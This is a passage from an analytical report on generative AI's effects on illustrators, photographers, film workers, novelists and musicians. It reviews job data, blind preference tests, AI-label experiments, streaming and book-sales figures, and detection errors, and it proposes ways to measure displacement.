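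The 17% fall in job posts for image creation and the pressure on human sellers in the image marketplace both support illustrators' accounts of their losses. The illustrators' survey can't give a reliable percentage for the profession, but together with the marketplace studies it makes a general loss of commissions hard to dismiss. Small, cheap jobs, such as work for social media, seem to be most at risk.

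The effect on photographers is less certain. Many report lost commissions, yet respondents' income rose, and the estimates of what they lost rest on very few answers. Clients can generate a picture of an imaginary kitchen for an advertisement, but they still need a photographer for a wedding or a portrait of their chief executive. Those who photograph products and backgrounds are probably losing more than average, though the survey results don't separate them.

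The largest job losses in the American figures are in film and television, but the case for blaming AI is weakest there because studios had many other reasons to cut jobs. Performers who depend on a live audience seem fairly safe, and dancers have the lowest exposure score in Makridis's examples. Actors and musicians who record their work can't rely on that protection, since a company may be able to imitate a voice without hiring the performer.

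### How to separate AI from other causes

For film, the most useful evidence would be the number of productions and the number of people who work on each. Suppose American studios make 100 films a year with 100 American workers on each, which adds up to 10,000 jobs. A few years later, only 7,000 jobs remain. The three main explanations would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Films a year | American workers per film | Workers abroad per film |
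|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Studios make fewer films | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Studios move work abroad | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Studios replace workers with AI | 100 | 70 | 0 |

Real data would show a mixture of these patterns, and smaller film budgets or older kinds of software could also produce the one in the last row. Researchers could narrow down the causes by comparing jobs within the same production. If studios hire fewer storyboard artists but as many camera operators as before, AI is a more likely cause than a smaller budget, which should affect both jobs.

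To measure lost commissions, researchers need records from clients, who know why they stopped hiring someone. A large advertising agency could introduce an image generator in half of its offices, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later. If the first group spent £400,000 on illustrators that year and the second spent £500,000, the tool probably reduced spending by about 20%, because both groups faced the same economy. The agency could also record whether the remaining commissions paid less or went to fewer people. The experiment would miss clients who stop using agencies, but tax records could show whether illustrators' total self-employed income was falling.

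Professional associations could improve their surveys without waiting for clients to cooperate. The Association of Illustrators, for example, could choose 400 members at random instead of sending an open link, pay them for their time and keep contacting them until nearly all had answered. Every year, it could ask the same people, including any who had left the profession, about their income, the number of commissions and the fee for each. A survey answered by 360 of those 400 would represent illustrators better than one answered by 5,000 people who chose to take part.

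## Do audiences accept machine-made work in place of human work?

A cheap substitute displaces a creative worker only if somebody accepts it. A company can generate a romance novel for a few dollars, but romance novelists lose nothing if nobody reads it. Audiences decide whether to accept a novel or a song, but clients choose advertisements, and the public has little say. When people don't know who made a work, they often like generated prose and pictures at least as much as human ones. Many object once they know a work was generated, but there is very little evidence on whether they stop buying.

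### Blind tests of prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, hired 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers earned $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific then compared human and AI excerpts side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

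In a second round, the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

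The published odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than the percentages do. If readers choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are about 2.8 to 1, and the odds of choosing the human one are about 0.35 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. The percentages for AI that was given only instructions come from reversing that calculation.

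Trained writers clearly rejected the ordinary models' output, but general readers slightly preferred it. A publisher selling to the general public might therefore not need fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones.

The writers would have charged about $25,000 for a 100,000-word novel. Fine-tuning a model and generating that much text cost a median of $81, though this leaves out the work of turning raw text into a publishable book. If an editor charged $5,000 for that work, the publisher would still save about 80%.

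A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a plot stays coherent for 300 pages. The writers were also imitating other people, which most novelists don't do for a living. The general readers barely agreed about quality, so their 70% preference for fine-tuned AI doesn't mean most of them would pick the same excerpts.

### Blind tests of pictures and music

In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers which of 50 pictures a human had made. Twenty-six were AI-generated, and the others ranged from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustrations. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were AI-generated.

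People who disliked AI art in general were only modestly less likely to choose an AI-generated picture as their favourite. Among those most negative about AI art, 47% did so, compared with 60% of the most positive. People also tended to assume that their favourite was human-made. They judged it to be so 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. In every opinion group, at least a third of people had an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made.

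People who make AI art submitted the generated pictures, so the pictures were probably better than typical output. Readers of one blog may also differ from people who buy art.

Music listeners seem to find it even harder to tell AI work from human work. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for the French streaming service Deezer, 97% could not tell two AI songs and one human song apart, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Someone tossing a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight. If the other 3% were the people who got all three right, listeners did worse than chance, probably because the AI songs sounded human to them.

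### What changes when people know

Researchers measure the effect of an AI label by showing everyone the same work and telling some of them that AI made it. In experiments that Chen and colleagues review, people liked paintings less when told that AI made them, and found them less beautiful, profound and valuable. The label also made music less appealing.

The penalty may be smaller for fiction. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude write two stories of about 200 words, then told some readers that the author was Claude and others that it was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer". The 254 people in the analysis rated the stories an average of 4.52 out of 7 with the AI label and 4.72 with the human one. That gap could be due to chance, but the true penalty could also be as large as about 0.6 points.

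The label had a much bigger effect on how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for J. Taylor and six for Claude. People who imagined more work enjoyed the story more, which fits Tracy Chevalier's point about hand-knitted jumpers. But Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of the original 300 participants who could not correctly recall who the label said had written the story, although it appeared just above the text. Some customers in a shop would also miss the label, so its effect there would probably be weaker.

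Todasco and Cesare's readers didn't have to pay for the stories, and a low price can outweigh a dislike of AI. Suppose a reader thinks a thriller is worth £8 if a person wrote it and £5 if a machine did. If the human thriller costs £7 and the generated one £1, she gains £1 in value by buying the first and £4 by buying the second. Labelling the second as AI-generated would change her choice only if it made the book worth less than £2 to her. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their blind test can't show how disclosure would affect readers, and that readers might buy generated books anyway because they cost less.

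### Half the uploads and very little of the listening

On peak days in June 2026, fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of the new music uploaded to Deezer, at about 90,000 a day. The share had been roughly 10% in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The AI-generated tracks received only 1–3% of streams. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports that more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music were entirely AI-generated but received less than 0.5% of listening.

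Many listeners have had little chance to hear AI music, so its small audience doesn't show that they have rejected it. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and says this is why few people listen to them. Comparing uploads with streams is also misleading, because the uploads are all new while the streams include decades of older songs. Most new human-made tracks probably attract few listeners too.

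Many people who upload AI tracks may not want human listeners. Fraudsters can upload thousands of tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. If that rate still applied in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up between about 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Deezer pays no royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent, so AI music currently takes little money from musicians there.

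That protection depends on the platforms' policies. In August 2026, Spotify announced that it would put an "AI Persona" badge on the profiles of fully AI-generated artists and stop recommending their music (Stereogum, *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations*, 2026). By October it had excluded 50 million tracks from recommendations (Houghton, *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, 2026). If a platform reversed its policy, AI music's share of listening could rise without any change in people's tastes.

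Some people already listen to AI music without realising it. In the latest survey for Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% brought at least one such track with them. These are different groups, and one track in a library of hundreds is little evidence of a change in taste. Still, the figures suggest that many people can't act on a preference for human music unless someone labels the tracks.

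### Novels that readers buy without being told

Book sales provide better evidence of what people will pay for. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the AI-detection program Pangram on the full text of each novel and matched the novels to daily sales. None of the books included a disclosure about whether they contained AI text.

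Books in which the program flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of sales, and only 10% of the top 5% of sellers. Readers were therefore less likely to choose them, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning one brought in $643,000 in its first year. So some readers buy novels containing a lot of AI text, at least when nobody tells them about it.

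Novels with no detected AI text also seem to have suffered. In seven of eight genres, their average revenue in the three months after release was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared last and was least common, and where revenue rose by 35%. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but a single exception could have other causes, such as fantasy becoming more popular.

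The true share of AI text may be higher, because detection programs can miss it. In the earlier experiment with imitated authors, Pangram detected 97% of the excerpts by ordinary models but only 3% of those by fine-tuned ones.

NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports that monthly releases of Amazon e-books grew from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimate that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Their figure is higher than the one in the study of genre novels, partly because that study left out titles with almost no sales. They also found that readers used AI books less, but mostly because of which authors used AI. A popular novelist who started using it might therefore lose few readers.

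### Who hides AI use, and who gets accused

Nearly 40% of new music is AI-generated or AI-assisted, and submitters labelled about a third of those tracks as human-made, according to *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026). Submitters have good reasons to hide their use of AI. Musicians who admit to being AI personas on Spotify lose recommendations that they could keep by lying, unless somebody found out. Writers risk more, as when Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after it was judged largely AI-generated in an outside analysis.

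Hidden AI use makes people suspicious of everyone, and their suspicions are often wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 illustrators secretly use AI, and a viewer judges each illustrator's work with 60% accuracy, the median score in the picture test. The viewer would suspect six of the 10 users and 36 of the 90 non-users, so six of every seven suspicions would be wrong.

Most people can't reliably tell AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites experiments in which 4,600 people recognised AI-written personal profiles only 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%, although people who use language models for writing every day do much better.

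Dibia also examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Reviewers accused a book of being AI-generated in only 4.4% of these reviews, but in 35.1% of those for books about generative AI. Some reviewers gave specific evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. An author who wrote every word can't easily disprove the second kind of accusation, and anyone considering the book will still see it.

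Nobody seems to have counted how many artists and writers are falsely accused of using AI, but research suggests who is most at risk. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that viewers associate abstract styles with machines, so abstract painters may attract more suspicion than portraitists. Their own results imply that people are quicker to suspect pictures they don't love, which would hurt beginners. Non-native speakers are also at risk because AI-writing detectors are biased against them. Those accused have to prove they did the work themselves, so some artists record themselves working.

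Good detection software makes fewer mistakes than people do, but even a low error rate harms many people on a large platform. Deezer, which sells its detector, says it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. If 90,000 human-made tracks arrived each day, up to nine could be wrongly flagged, or about 3,300 a year. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human-written excerpts in the experiment with imitated authors, but with so small a sample, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 2%.

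### Where people still choose human work

Demand for human work seems most likely to last where people want a particular person, such as a favourite singer or novelist. But loyalty to a singer may not protect everyone who works on the album. In the survey for Deezer, 54% of people said it was unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for that artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one. Readers may similarly insist on a human novelist but not care whether a person drew the cover.

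Demand for human work is weakest where people want a certain kind of product and don't mind who made it. Buyers on the image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied accepted generated pictures as substitutes for human ones. Among the self-published novels, books without AI text had a smaller lead in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another book, so they lose only time if they dislike it. Human-made background music is probably vulnerable for the same reason. About a third of respondents to a survey by the data company Luminate were indifferent to AI music, although overall interest in it was falling, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

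Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that excludes AI-generated music, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). In Deezer's survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter such music out, and use of the switch may soon show whether listeners act on that preference. If only 5% turn it on, many of the others may not care much, though some will never open the settings. Deezer could distinguish between these explanations by turning the switch on by default for a random half of new subscribers and comparing how many people in each half change the setting.

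An online bookshop could directly measure how an AI label affects sales by randomly showing or hiding an accurate label on the same novels. If 5% of visitors normally buy a book and the label cuts that to 4%, the shop would need about 6,700 visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It should run the test at full price and again at a steep discount. If the label reduced sales only at full price, disclosure would do little to protect novelists from very cheap AI-written books.
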